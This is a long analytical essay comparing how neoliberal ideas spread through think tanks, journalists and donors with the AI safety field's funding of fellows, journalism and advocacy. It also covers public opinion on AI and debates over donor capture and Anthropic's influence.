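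The study could then test Horizon's account against its critics'. If Horizon is right, members with a fellow should ask better-informed questions about subjects they already cared about. If Raji is right, their questions should move towards catastrophic risk, whatever their earlier interests. Researchers would need each member's earlier record to tell the difference.

The main obstacle to measuring the effect of fellows is how few there are. Suppose 30 per cent of offices without a fellow introduce a bill on AI risk in a two-year Congress, and having a fellow raises this to 45 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that large an effect, researchers would need about 160 offices with a fellow and 160 without. The Examiner counted 15 congressional placements. Studying questions at hearings would help, because members ask questions far more often than they introduce bills,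 although questions from one member are not independent of each other. Combining Horizon's fellows with those of TechCongress and similar programmes would help more.

Researchers would also need to know which offices asked for a fellow but did not get one. Horizon and TechCongress are the organisations most likely to have those records.

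## Did the ideas travel through journalists or straight to the public?

Hayek told Fisher to win over teachers and writers first, and he counted journalists among the "second-hand dealers in ideas". But Fisher had first read Hayek's argument in a mass-market magazine. The neoliberals tried to influence journalists and also appealed directly to the public. The AI safety field now funds both kinds of work, and its members disagree about whether appealing directly to the public is wise.

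### Millions of readers and a few converts

The American publisher of *The Road to Serfdom* expected to sell between 900 and 3,000 copies (Wikipedia, *The Road to Serfdom*). The first printing of 2,000 sold out at once, and sales passed 30,000 within six months (University of Chicago Press, *The Road to Serfdom*). In April 1945, *Reader's Digest* ran a 20-page condensation in an issue with a press run of several million. The editors put it at the front of the magazine, which they have never done with another condensed book, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *The Road to Serfdom*. The Book-of-the-Month Club distributed more than 600,000 copies of the condensed version. Even the trade magazine *Surplus Record* urged its readers to get it (Surplus Record, *Publisher Page May 1945*, 1945).

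These numbers measure exposure, and nobody recorded what most of the readers thought. In July 1945 British voters elected a Labour government that wanted much of what Hayek opposed. The effects that historians can trace came through a few readers with money, including Fisher and the head of the Volker Fund.

Friedman's column in *Newsweek* is also hard to assess, because regular readers got the case against him from the same magazine. From 1966, *Newsweek* ran columns by Friedman, Paul Samuelson and Henry Wallich in rotation. Friedman wrote about 300 before he stopped in 1984. Alkire and Ritchie note that Samuelson, his best-known opponent, wrote for 15 years.

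In January 1980 American public television began showing *Free to Choose*, ten programmes in which Friedman presented a film and then argued with invited guests. The guests on the schools episode included the head of a teachers' union. *Taking Ideas to Action Around the World* (Wagner, 2020) credits the series with educating millions and preparing the ground for Reagan. Wagner was a vice-president of the Heritage Foundation, and she gives no audience figures or polls. The series aired after Thatcher had taken office and Volcker had changed the Federal Reserve's methods. Reagan filmed an endorsement, but he had agreed with Friedman for years.

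Wagner's account of school choice is more careful. Friedman proposed in 1955 that parents should be able to spend public money at a school of their choice, and the first American programme began in Milwaukee in 1990, championed by a Democratic state legislator. The television episode, a damning federal report on schools, privately funded scholarships and campaigns by parents all came in between. Wagner explains the change with the "Overton window", the think-tank leader Joseph Overton's idea of a range of policies that politicians can support without losing office. Her history makes it plausible that the series helped to widen the window, but it gives no way to separate Friedman's influence from that of the other events.

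### The journalists who changed their minds

*The Times* of London offers much better evidence, because there is a record of particular people there changing their views. Peter Jay, its economics editor from 1967 to 1977, went to Washington in 1969 and became interested in Friedman's ideas. William Rees-Mogg, the editor, later called sending him there the most influential decision he had made. Rees-Mogg himself converted in 1973 and began to attend Mont Pelerin Society meetings. Petley documents that Jay took part in IEA symposiums and co-wrote pamphlets for the institute, and that Rees-Mogg wrote one on money and democracy. In September 1974 the paper published a speech in which Keith Joseph blamed inflation on the money supply, and Rees-Mogg's editorial called his main argument "unquestionably right".

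Jay, a Labour supporter and James Callaghan's son-in-law, wrote the key passages of Callaghan's 1976 speech on the limits of public spending. So Friedman's argument reached a Labour prime minister through a journalist, while the government's lenders were pressing it in the same direction. Three Conservative chancellors later told the historian Daniel Stedman Jones that Jay's writing had helped turn opinion against Keynesian methods. In the London Review of Books article *Monetarism and History*, Ian Gilmour, a Conservative who opposed monetarism, also named Jay as the man who brought it from America.

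The IEA can claim less of the credit, because Jay took up Friedman's ideas in Washington and the institute gave him platforms and prestige afterwards. After the columnist Harold Wincott died in 1969, Ralph Harris led the founding of the Wincott Foundation, which runs an annual lecture and awards for financial journalism. Harris hoped to raise £100,000 and soon had more (Owen 2019, *Harold Wincott*). Friedman gave the first lecture, and Jay and Samuel Brittan of the *Financial Times* were among the early prizewinners. Rewarding journalists who already agree does not convert them, though a prize may encourage colleagues to follow. The foundation did not invite only allies, since its second lecturer was James Meade, an economist on the left.

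The IEA had little need to convert anyone at the *Daily Telegraph*. Maurice Green, its editor from 1964 to 1974, belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, and Seldon wrote more than 60 articles for the paper in the 1960s. This gave the IEA an audience of Conservative readers and Green a supply of serious articles.

Writers disagree about how far Brittan supported monetarism. Owen, who edited the *Financial Times* in the 1980s, says Brittan had moved from Keynesian to broadly monetarist views by the early 1970s, and the Institute of Economic Affairs calls him one of the earliest advocates of Friedman's attack on the postwar consensus. Petley leaves the *Financial Times* out of his study partly because Brittan was much more critical of monetarism and of how politicians used it. Brittan could have accepted the theory but disliked what politicians did with it.

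A 1975 article in The Spectator, apparently Brittan's own recollection, describes an earlier circle that included Rees-Mogg and Nigel Lawson, with Jay close to it while he was still a Treasury official. These journalists were exchanging ideas before 1967, so the think tanks probably joined a discussion that had already begun. Schifferes describes Jay and Brittan as working closely with think tanks and strongly influencing both main parties. Petley is more cautious. He argues that the papers made free-market ideas respectable and familiar, but that nobody can measure how far they changed opinion.

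### Paying for reporters on AI

The nearest counterpart to the Wincott Foundation is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which began in 2022. Its fellows spend three months in training, with a remote course on AI and journalism, and then nine months in a newsroom (Tarbell Center, *Fellowship*). Hosts have included *Time*, Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Guardian*, and the annual class grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell also gives grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual stories (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*).

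In October 2026 the Tarbell Center promised newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, names the first two recipients. A team at NPR, the American public radio network, received $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, received $480,000. Its grant priorities include the leading AI companies, lobbying, AI incidents and the labour market.

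Nearly all of Tarbell's money comes from AI safety donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million since 2022, 89 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving and 8 per cent from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn, like Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Tarbell says it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But its recruiting post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, says journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Both statements may be sincere, since a donor can want more coverage of a subject and leave the conclusions to reporters. The IEA similarly told companies it would not say what they wanted.

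Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a specialist outlet on AI policy (Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*). Transformer has printed some of the fullest accounts of the field's dispute over popular movements, so the field's donors pay for much of the coverage of disagreements on their own side. It publishes opinion as well as news, and in November 2026 its editor called on Nvidia's chief executive to resign.

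Books and videos go straight to the public. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* spread its warning far beyond the field and, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. As with *The Road to Serfdom*, a few well-placed readers mattered more than sales, but some of Bostrom's responded by building the technology. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they ask ordinary readers to support an international halt. The Frame Fellowship trains people for eight weeks to make videos about AI risk for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

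### OpenAI's complaint and the newsrooms' replies

In October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* reported that at least seven charities critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas from the company as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, and that they saw the demands as intimidation. A Tarbell fellow wrote the article. Tani's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025) revealed that OpenAI had privately complained to NBC that one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helped fund Tarbell. NBC then added a disclosure.

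OpenAI objected to the funding rather than the reporting. The institute gave Tarbell $150,000, less than 1 per cent of its income, which could hardly have bought the story. Even so, readers had a right to know about the connection, and NBC disclosed it only after OpenAI, the subject of the story, complained.

People at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's owner, who would not speak on the record, told Tani that newsroom editors direct the fellows. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said the centre never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic, but advised editors to think twice about reporters whose pay comes from a group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had taken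 a fellow and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* tried to show that the fellowship affects what reporters write. The newspaper reviewed stories by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. Other stories covered deepfakes, cheating and chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and a few were favourable. But the newspaper did not compare the fellows with other reporters, who were writing about the same subjects. A fair test would compare each fellow's stories with those of colleagues on the same desk in the same months. Tarbell could also influence coverage without biasing the stories, because a newsroom that is laying off staff can now afford one more reporter on AI.

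A second dispute arose in November 2026, when the partisan American site ZeroHedge alleged that a newly hired *New York Times* opinion writer had taken $50,000 from a residency at the Omidyar Network, a charity that owns shares in Anthropic. The newspaper had published the writer's article about Anthropic's staff on the day the company set the price of its shares, without mentioning the residency. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), which relayed the story, Omidyar said its residents have full editorial independence. Tarbell, which had also supported the writer, said it had paid only for an earlier article about data centres, which disclosed the grant. There is no direct evidence that a funder influenced the article about Anthropic's staff.

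AI companies pay for journalism too. In July 2026, OpenAI renewed its partnership with the American Journalism Project, promising $5 million plus $3 million in technology credits over two years (Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026)). The Pulitzer Center, which runs a rival fellowship, criticises both camps. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), it accuses technology companies of capturing the media through grants and pushing "extinction narratives". Its own nine fellows report on subjects such as surveillance and data centres. Editors who refused money from everyone with an interest in AI would have few backers left, so disclosing the funding in every relevant story is the more practical safeguard.

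### The case against a movement

The most thorough argument for continuing to work through experts and officials is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which the policy writer Anton Leicht published in September 2025. Leicht notes that the field keeps changing its demands. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would by now be campaigning for something unworkable. Supporters join for a particular demand and see any change to it as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but AI safety campaigners could not point to a visible fall in the risk of extinction.

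Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards whatever its members care about most, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that do little about catastrophic risk. He also thinks organisers would weaken the support they already have. The Senate's rejection of the ban on state AI laws persuaded him that officials respond to public anger when they believe it is spontaneous, and he thinks they would discount phone calls they could trace to a funder. He would prefer narrow groups with credible members, such as Encode, with its young activists.

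Leicht's advice is close to Hayek's, but his reasons are different. Hayek thought intellectuals decide what the public will eventually believe, while Leicht thinks much of the public already agrees and that organising it would do harm. His assumption that experts can keep control of the subject by staying quiet is weaker.

### The case for one

PauseAI, which organises protests for a halt to advanced AI development, distrusts the companies that many AI safety researchers work with. Felix de Simone of its American branch told Transformer that climate campaigners learned not to let industry set the narrative. He wants the movement to stay out of party politics and to be open to anyone who accepts the group's proposed solutions, whatever their reason. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, both briefs legislators and encourages the public to write to them.

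Others argue that the quiet approach has already failed. Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the industry now has far more money for politics than its critics. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety will never match that power unless it joins constituencies that have power of their own. He expects Congress to legislate whether or not it does, and to serve whichever groups turn up. On this view, concern about jobs and surveillance draws people into the larger argument rather than distracting from it.

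The protests have been small so far. A few activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies in 2025, and a march past Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue tend not to like protesting.

Leicht's fear about extremists has some support. The Center for AI Safety hired a broadcaster to lead its public work in 2025 and parted with him just over two weeks later, after recordings emerged of him talking about burning down the laboratories. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. A writer at Transformer argued that a broader movement would give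 angry people something better to do, but one case cannot show whether organising prevents violence or encourages it.

### What studies of protest have found

Andreas Madestam and colleagues, in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), used rainfall to measure the effect of protest turnout. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country. Rain keeps people at home whatever their politics, so the economists compared rainy places with similar dry ones. Dry places had larger rallies and, the next year, more Republican votes, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester produced well over one extra vote. This is strong evidence that a movement can change policy, but the Tea Party had a major party to work through and a simple demand that it never had to revise.

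Peaceful and violent protests tend to move voters in opposite directions. The political scientist Omar Wasow, in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans.

A confrontational minority can still help its moderate allies. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in 2022 experiments on the "radical flank" that extreme tactics by one faction raised support for a moderate one, because the moderates looked more reasonable beside it. The research group Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked motorways, with making home insulation a national subject even though the public disliked the group. Moderate organisations then won changes in policy. Leicht accepts this pattern but says it depends on voters being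 able to tell the factions apart. In AI safety, most factions share the same few donors and the same arguments, so journalists and opponents can easily link them.

### What the public thinks

Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said it was too slow. The next month, Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found this in all five. The comparison includes a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An NBC News poll cited by Transformer found that AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement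 agency.

Opinion varies more between countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Britain, 72 per cent of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2025 said they would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62 per cent in 2023.

In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. This is compatible with the 73 per cent result, because a person can agree when asked that AI might threaten humanity, but think about work the rest of the time. Politicians are more likely to act on the concerns that people think about day to day.

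The timing of the rise in public worry about AI only partly shows where it came from. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and stood at 50 per cent in 2025. The public's first experience of ChatGPT and the open letters about extinction both fell within the eight months of the rise, so the trend cannot show how much each contributed.

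In an experiment reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, and no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. Participants still worried more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. The warnings therefore persuade people, at least for the few minutes a survey lasts, and they do not seem to crowd out other concerns, as Deborah Raji feared they would in Congress.

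Nobody has run a comparable experiment on data centres or on losing work to a machine. For now, the best guess is that most of the political energy comes from direct experience and worries about jobs, and that the risk arguments give people a reason many will accept when they hear it. That would suit McCoy's coalition better than it would suit a movement built on extinction risk alone, but it would also make the drift that Leicht predicts more likely.

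## Who paid, and what did the money do to the ideas?

Rival groups of AI donors spent more than $70 million on the American elections of November 2026. Much of the money on both sides came from people and companies that profit from AI. The organised neoliberals also relied on donors who stood to gain from their ideas, and historians have had much longer to work out what those donors got.

Capture happens when an idea changes to suit the interests of the people who pay for it. Donations alone don't prove capture, because donors usually look for people who already agree with them. The cases worth studying are those in which the doctrine conflicted with the donors' interests.

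### The neoliberals' donors

The Volker Fund's money came from a home-furnishings business in Kansas City. William Volker created the fund in 1932 to help the needy and improve the city's schools and health care. In the 1940s his nephew Harold Luhnow, who also ran the business, began spending the fund's money on free-market economics. The fund's net income in 1952 was $1.2 million, according to an article on ProMarket, a blog at the University of Chicago's business school.

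John M. Olin made his fortune in chemicals and ammunition. His foundation spent about $50 million on law and economics in law schools and another $20 million on individual research and special programmes, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*. Some of the money paid for seminars like those Manne had started for judges. Olin had told his trustees to spend everything within a generation, and the foundation closed in 2005. In Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008), Robert Litan said the field had lost its funding and momentum, though he also blamed scholars for making it too mathematical to follow.

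In *How Effective is Conservative Philanthropy?*, Schambra recalls the writer Irving Kristol telling American companies to stop paying for self-serving praise of business and to copy the foundations that had built up progressive scholarship. The Olin, Scaife and Bradley foundations took Kristol's advice and supported scholars for decades without demanding quick results. Schambra, who worked in conservative philanthropy himself, thinks rich companies would have paid for free-market economics anyway, and that the foundations' distinctive contribution was to pay for the study of the American founders.

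In Britain the IEA relied on annual subscriptions from companies. Tobacco Tactics' *IEA*, a page compiled from the tobacco industry's archives, dates the first money from British American Tobacco to 1963. By 1980 the company was giving £5,000 a year. In 1985 the IEA's Ralph Harris asked it to join the top subscribers, BP, Shell, ICI, Beecham and McAlpine, which each gave £10,000, and it agreed. DeSmog's *Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA)* reports that the institute admitted in 2018 that BP had paid every year since 1967.

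Companies gain a great deal from lower taxes, fewer rules and weaker unions, even if their owners don't share Hayek's views. But a company benefits from a general tax cut whether or not it has paid a think tank, so each can leave the funding to others. This may be why the IEA's largest subscribers gave so little for firms of their size, and why a few committed individuals such as Luhnow and Olin mattered so much.

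### What the IEA's subscribers got

The IEA told companies that it would not say what they wanted, but in 1998 John Blundell wrote to the Tobacco Institute, the American cigarette makers' lobby, that the IEA "offers a tremendous strategic advantage to the Tobacco Institute". At the time, IEA writers were arguing in newspapers that bans on cigarette advertising do not reduce smoking, and in 1999 the IEA published a study that reached the same conclusion.

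This is weak evidence of capture, because a believer in free markets would probably oppose an advertising ban without any tobacco money. The money may have had more effect on the choice of subject. An institute can publish only so many papers, so each one on cigarette advertising displaces another, perhaps one that no subscriber cares about. Yamey's 1960 paper is some evidence against such influence, because it attacked a practice that many manufacturers used to control prices.

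Undisclosed payments are harder to excuse. In 2000 the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) published a pamphlet by the philosopher Roger Scruton that attacked the World Health Organization's campaign against tobacco. A leaked email later showed that Japan Tobacco was paying Scruton £4,500 a month. He said the IEA had commissioned the pamphlet independently, but admitted that he should have declared the payments. New Statesman's *The IEA's "Brexit-influencing game" shows think tanks are open to abuse* (2018) describes an undercover investigation by the Guardian and Greenpeace, which alleged that £42,500 could influence an IEA report. The IEA says its supporters never dictate its conclusions, but outsiders cannot check this because it lets donors stay anonymous.

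### How Chicago stopped fearing big business

Monopoly is a better test of whether money changed the ideas, because the doctrine on it at first conflicted with the donors' interests. Robert Van Horn shows in *Chicago's Shifting Attitude Toward Concentrations of Business Power (1934–1962)* that Chicago's free-market economists of the 1930s feared big companies as well as big government. Henry Simons wrote in a 1934 pamphlet that "the great enemy of democracy is monopoly, in all its forms", and he included giant corporations and trade unions. He wanted the government to break up the largest companies and stop manufacturers from owning shares in one another. Friedman, Stigler and Aaron Director all admired the pamphlet.

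Luhnow offered Hayek money to write an American version of *The Road to Serfdom*. After negotiation they settled on the Free Market Study, a research project at Chicago's law school with Director in charge. Luhnow said he aimed to "keep control" of organisations he funded, and asked for two of the fund's supporters to sit on an advisory committee. Simons died in June 1946, before the project began, and Hayek urged Director to come to Chicago to keep Simons's tradition alive.

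In November 1946 Director offered the group two views of the few large firms that dominated many industries. Either they made the economy less equal and less efficient, or they had mostly won their position through competition and used resources best. The next spring, at the first Mont Pelerin meeting, he sided with Simons and called for limits on the size of corporations, bans on harmful mergers and shorter patents. Supporters of the Volker Fund were in the audience. That November one of them, Leonard Read, complained to Director that Simons's collected essays promoted collectivism, and Luhnow asked Hayek to "press Director" to convene the committee.

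By 1950 Director had changed his mind. He wrote in a book review that competition tended to destroy monopoly of every kind, and in 1951 he said competition could control even the largest corporations. Warren Nutter, whose research the project had paid for, found no significant growth of monopoly since 1900.

From 1952, a successor called the Antitrust Project went further. Robert Bork argued that a merger between a company and its supplier adds nothing to monopoly power. John McGee argued that the Supreme Court had been wrong to rule against the Standard Oil trust in 1911. That ruling had made Standard Oil of Indiana a separate company, and it was one of the firms that funded the project.

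### Did the Volker Fund change Director's mind?

There is good evidence that the fund wanted Director to abandon Simons. In a book chapter, Van Horn reports that around 1950 the fund threatened to remove Director as leader because it would not accept Simons's views, a passage the journalist Matt Stoller has quoted. The same chapter quotes Jacob Viner, who had left Chicago for Princeton in 1946, recalling that a conference Director helped run with the fund's money was so "loaded" that it amused him.

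It is less clear whether the pressure worked. The threat and the change of mind both date from about 1950, so it matters which came first. Van Horn writes on ProMarket that Director and his colleagues "would have realized" that championing Simons would cost them corporate money, but this is his inference, not something they wrote. In his law-review article, he gives a different main cause. Socialists argued that monopoly was bound to grow, so the state might as well take over, and Director could answer them more completely if competition destroyed monopolies than if the government had to keep breaking them up. Henderson complains that Stoller barely considers whether the arguments simply convinced Director.

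An unsigned review, *Building Chicago Economics* (2013), makes the fullest case that nobody bought the Chicago school. The reviewer points out that rich people have always supported writers who agree with them, and that Karl Marx lived for decades on the profits of a cotton mill. Americans had also lost interest in antitrust by the early 1950s, including people on the left who had no contact with Chicago. Chicago economists became more relaxed about trade unions in the same years. Few employers would have paid for Friedman's 1951 conclusion that unions had a negligible effect on wages.

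The point about unions is the strongest of these. The point about like-minded donors fits Director badly, because he held the views Luhnow disliked at the time Luhnow began paying for his work. Luhnow had picked Hayek, and Hayek had brought in Director. Law & Liberty's *The Punctuated Evolution of Chicago Economics* describes another explanation, the biographer Lanny Ebenstein's, that Chicago changed because of who arrived and left around 1946. That helps explain the change in the department but not in Director, who changed his mind after he arrived.

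The research did not settle the matter either. Viner also valued evidence, but he was still hostile to big business in 1959, years after Nutter's study.

*Did Corporations Fund the Rise of Law and Economics*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that the Volker Fund was a charity and that companies paid only for a few three-year fellowships and a two-week seminar. Kolasky (2021) likewise describes the money from Standard Oil of Indiana, International Harvester and Sears Roebuck as additional funding for the project. The objection is fair to the companies, but it leaves out Luhnow, who ran the fund, and the head of a charity can threaten to dismiss a researcher as easily as a company can.

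The fund probably made Director's old opinion harder to keep, rather than dictating his new one. It then helped to keep researchers working on the new one for years. The evidence on how much this affected the law is mixed. *Antitrust's Right Turn in the Late 1970s* (Bush, Glick and Lozada, 2025) finds capture by big business a more persuasive explanation than scientific consensus for why American policy turned against antitrust enforcement. But Manne's course, which companies also helped to fund, had no clear effect on antitrust rulings.

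### Rescuing the banks

Bank rescues test whether politicians acted on their professed belief that reckless lenders should bear their own losses. In May 1984 Reagan's regulators saved Continental Illinois, one of the ten largest American banks, and protected all its depositors and creditors, including the uninsured ones. That October, while Thatcher was prime minister, the Bank of England bought the failing Johnson Matthey Bankers for £1. In 2008 George W. Bush asked Congress for $700 billion to support the financial system, and later said he had "abandoned free-market principles to save the free-market system".

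Some of this was compatible with the theory. Friedman blamed the Federal Reserve for letting thousands of banks fail in the 1930s, so he had no objection in principle to lending to banks during a panic. Protecting people who had invested in a badly run bank is much harder to reconcile with his views.

In September 2008 more than a hundred economists, many of them at the University of Chicago, wrote to congressional leaders about the proposed financial rescue, arguing that investors who take risks for profit must also bear the losses. House Republicans voted against the plan by about two to one when it first came to the floor. But Edwin Meese and Stuart Butler of the Heritage Foundation called it "vital and acceptable". Staff at the think tank closest to legislators thus made an emergency exception to the doctrine that the professors upheld.

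The letter counts against the view that free-market ideas were only ever a cover for business. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *This is water or is it neoliberalism* also rejects that view, although its author is critical of neoliberalism. The bailouts fit Vaughan's warning about co-option better than they fit the idea of a cover for business. Wealthy interests could get bailouts without economists' approval, from politicians who had used the economists' arguments for other purposes.

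### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving has probably supplied more than half of AI safety's philanthropic money, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its share of each organisation's funding varies widely, as the grants to Tarbell and Horizon show. Jaan Tallinn gives tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks invited evaluators to recommend grants. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

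In 2022 the field briefly had a third very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened the FTX Future Fund in February, and it committed well over $100 million that year. In November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange could not pay because Bankman-Fried had used their deposits elsewhere. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some organisations never received grants they had planned around, and the bankruptcy lawyers asked others to give money back. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return nearly $27 million. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

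The collapse of FTX left AI safety more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna than before. The IEA had guarded against this kind of shock by seeking many small gifts.

Anthropic may soon change that. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company matched shares that early employees, some of them effective altruists, promised to charity. At that price, 0.25 per cent of the company is worth about $4.4 billion, more than Coefficient Giving had directed to all its causes combined by late 2025. Nobody yet knows how much of this wealth will go to AI safety, or how soon.

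The new money would also make independence harder. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could detect AI systems that escape human control. It identifies sustained funding from outside the industry as the most valuable step, and suggests that philanthropists could pay for a monitoring body now. If the philanthropists' wealth consists of Anthropic shares, the body's funding would depend on the success of one of the companies it watches.

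Luhnow's donations supported ideas that would help businesses like his own, whereas many of AI safety's donors own shares in the industry that the ideas they fund would restrain. Their financial interests therefore conflict with the cause, and could influence their giving without anyone being dishonest. A donor who sincerely fears advanced AI might still prefer published safety frameworks to a halt in development, and might find the researchers who recommend frameworks more sensible. If capture happens in AI safety, it should show up as milder proposals and a preference for rules that the richest companies already meet.

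### The charge that safety helps the incumbents

Critics of AI safety accuse it of a different kind of capture, using a theory borrowed from the neoliberals. In 1971 Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. The economist Bruce Yandle added the image of bootleggers and Baptists in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers quietly supported them because the bans increased their own sales. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the image to AI in 2023, casting AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

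In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the rush of state laws. The charge had some basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license advanced AI, and a company with hundreds of lawyers can get a licence more easily than one with few. SB 53 also turned practices Anthropic had already adopted into legal duties.

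Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A law that raises costs only for the leading companies is unlikely to keep out start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill, and they would have had no reason to do so if it protected them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a campaign against state regulation. The accusation is therefore more convincing against a licensing system than against the disclosure laws that states have passed.

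On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety together. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

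Sacks thinks Anthropic uses safety against its rivals, while the subscribers think competing companies used it together against their customers. The subscribers will need to prove an agreement, since competitors may lawfully express the same opinion. But companies that do cooperate face serious legal danger. Even Bork, who wanted courts to allow most mergers, thought the law should stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

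### Where Anthropic and independent advocates disagreed

If Anthropic's wealth were distorting the field, we would expect its view to prevail when it disagrees with independent campaigners. Three such disagreements are on the public record.

The first dispute was over when California could sue under SB 1047. The campaigners who sponsored the bill wanted the state to be able to act against a careless company before anyone was hurt. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to penalise companies mainly after a catastrophe. The legislature adopted much of this in August, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

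In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised New York's RAISE Act as too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the State Senate, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Governor Hochul later narrowed the bill until it resembled California's law, which Anthropic had supported.

The largest disagreement is about whether to build more powerful systems at all. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI have asked for a halt since 2023, while Anthropic has kept training new models. No government has imposed one.

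All three outcomes were closer to Anthropic's position than to the campaigners', but that doesn't show that Anthropic decided them. Other companies wanted weaker rules than Anthropic did, so a compromise between them and the campaigners would tend to end up near Anthropic's position anyway. Anthropic and the campaigners have also won together, as when the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in July 2025. It would be a clearer sign of capture if campaigners dropped a demand after taking Anthropic money, and that didn't happen in any of the three cases.

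### The super PACs of 2026

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one focused on AI, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million together.

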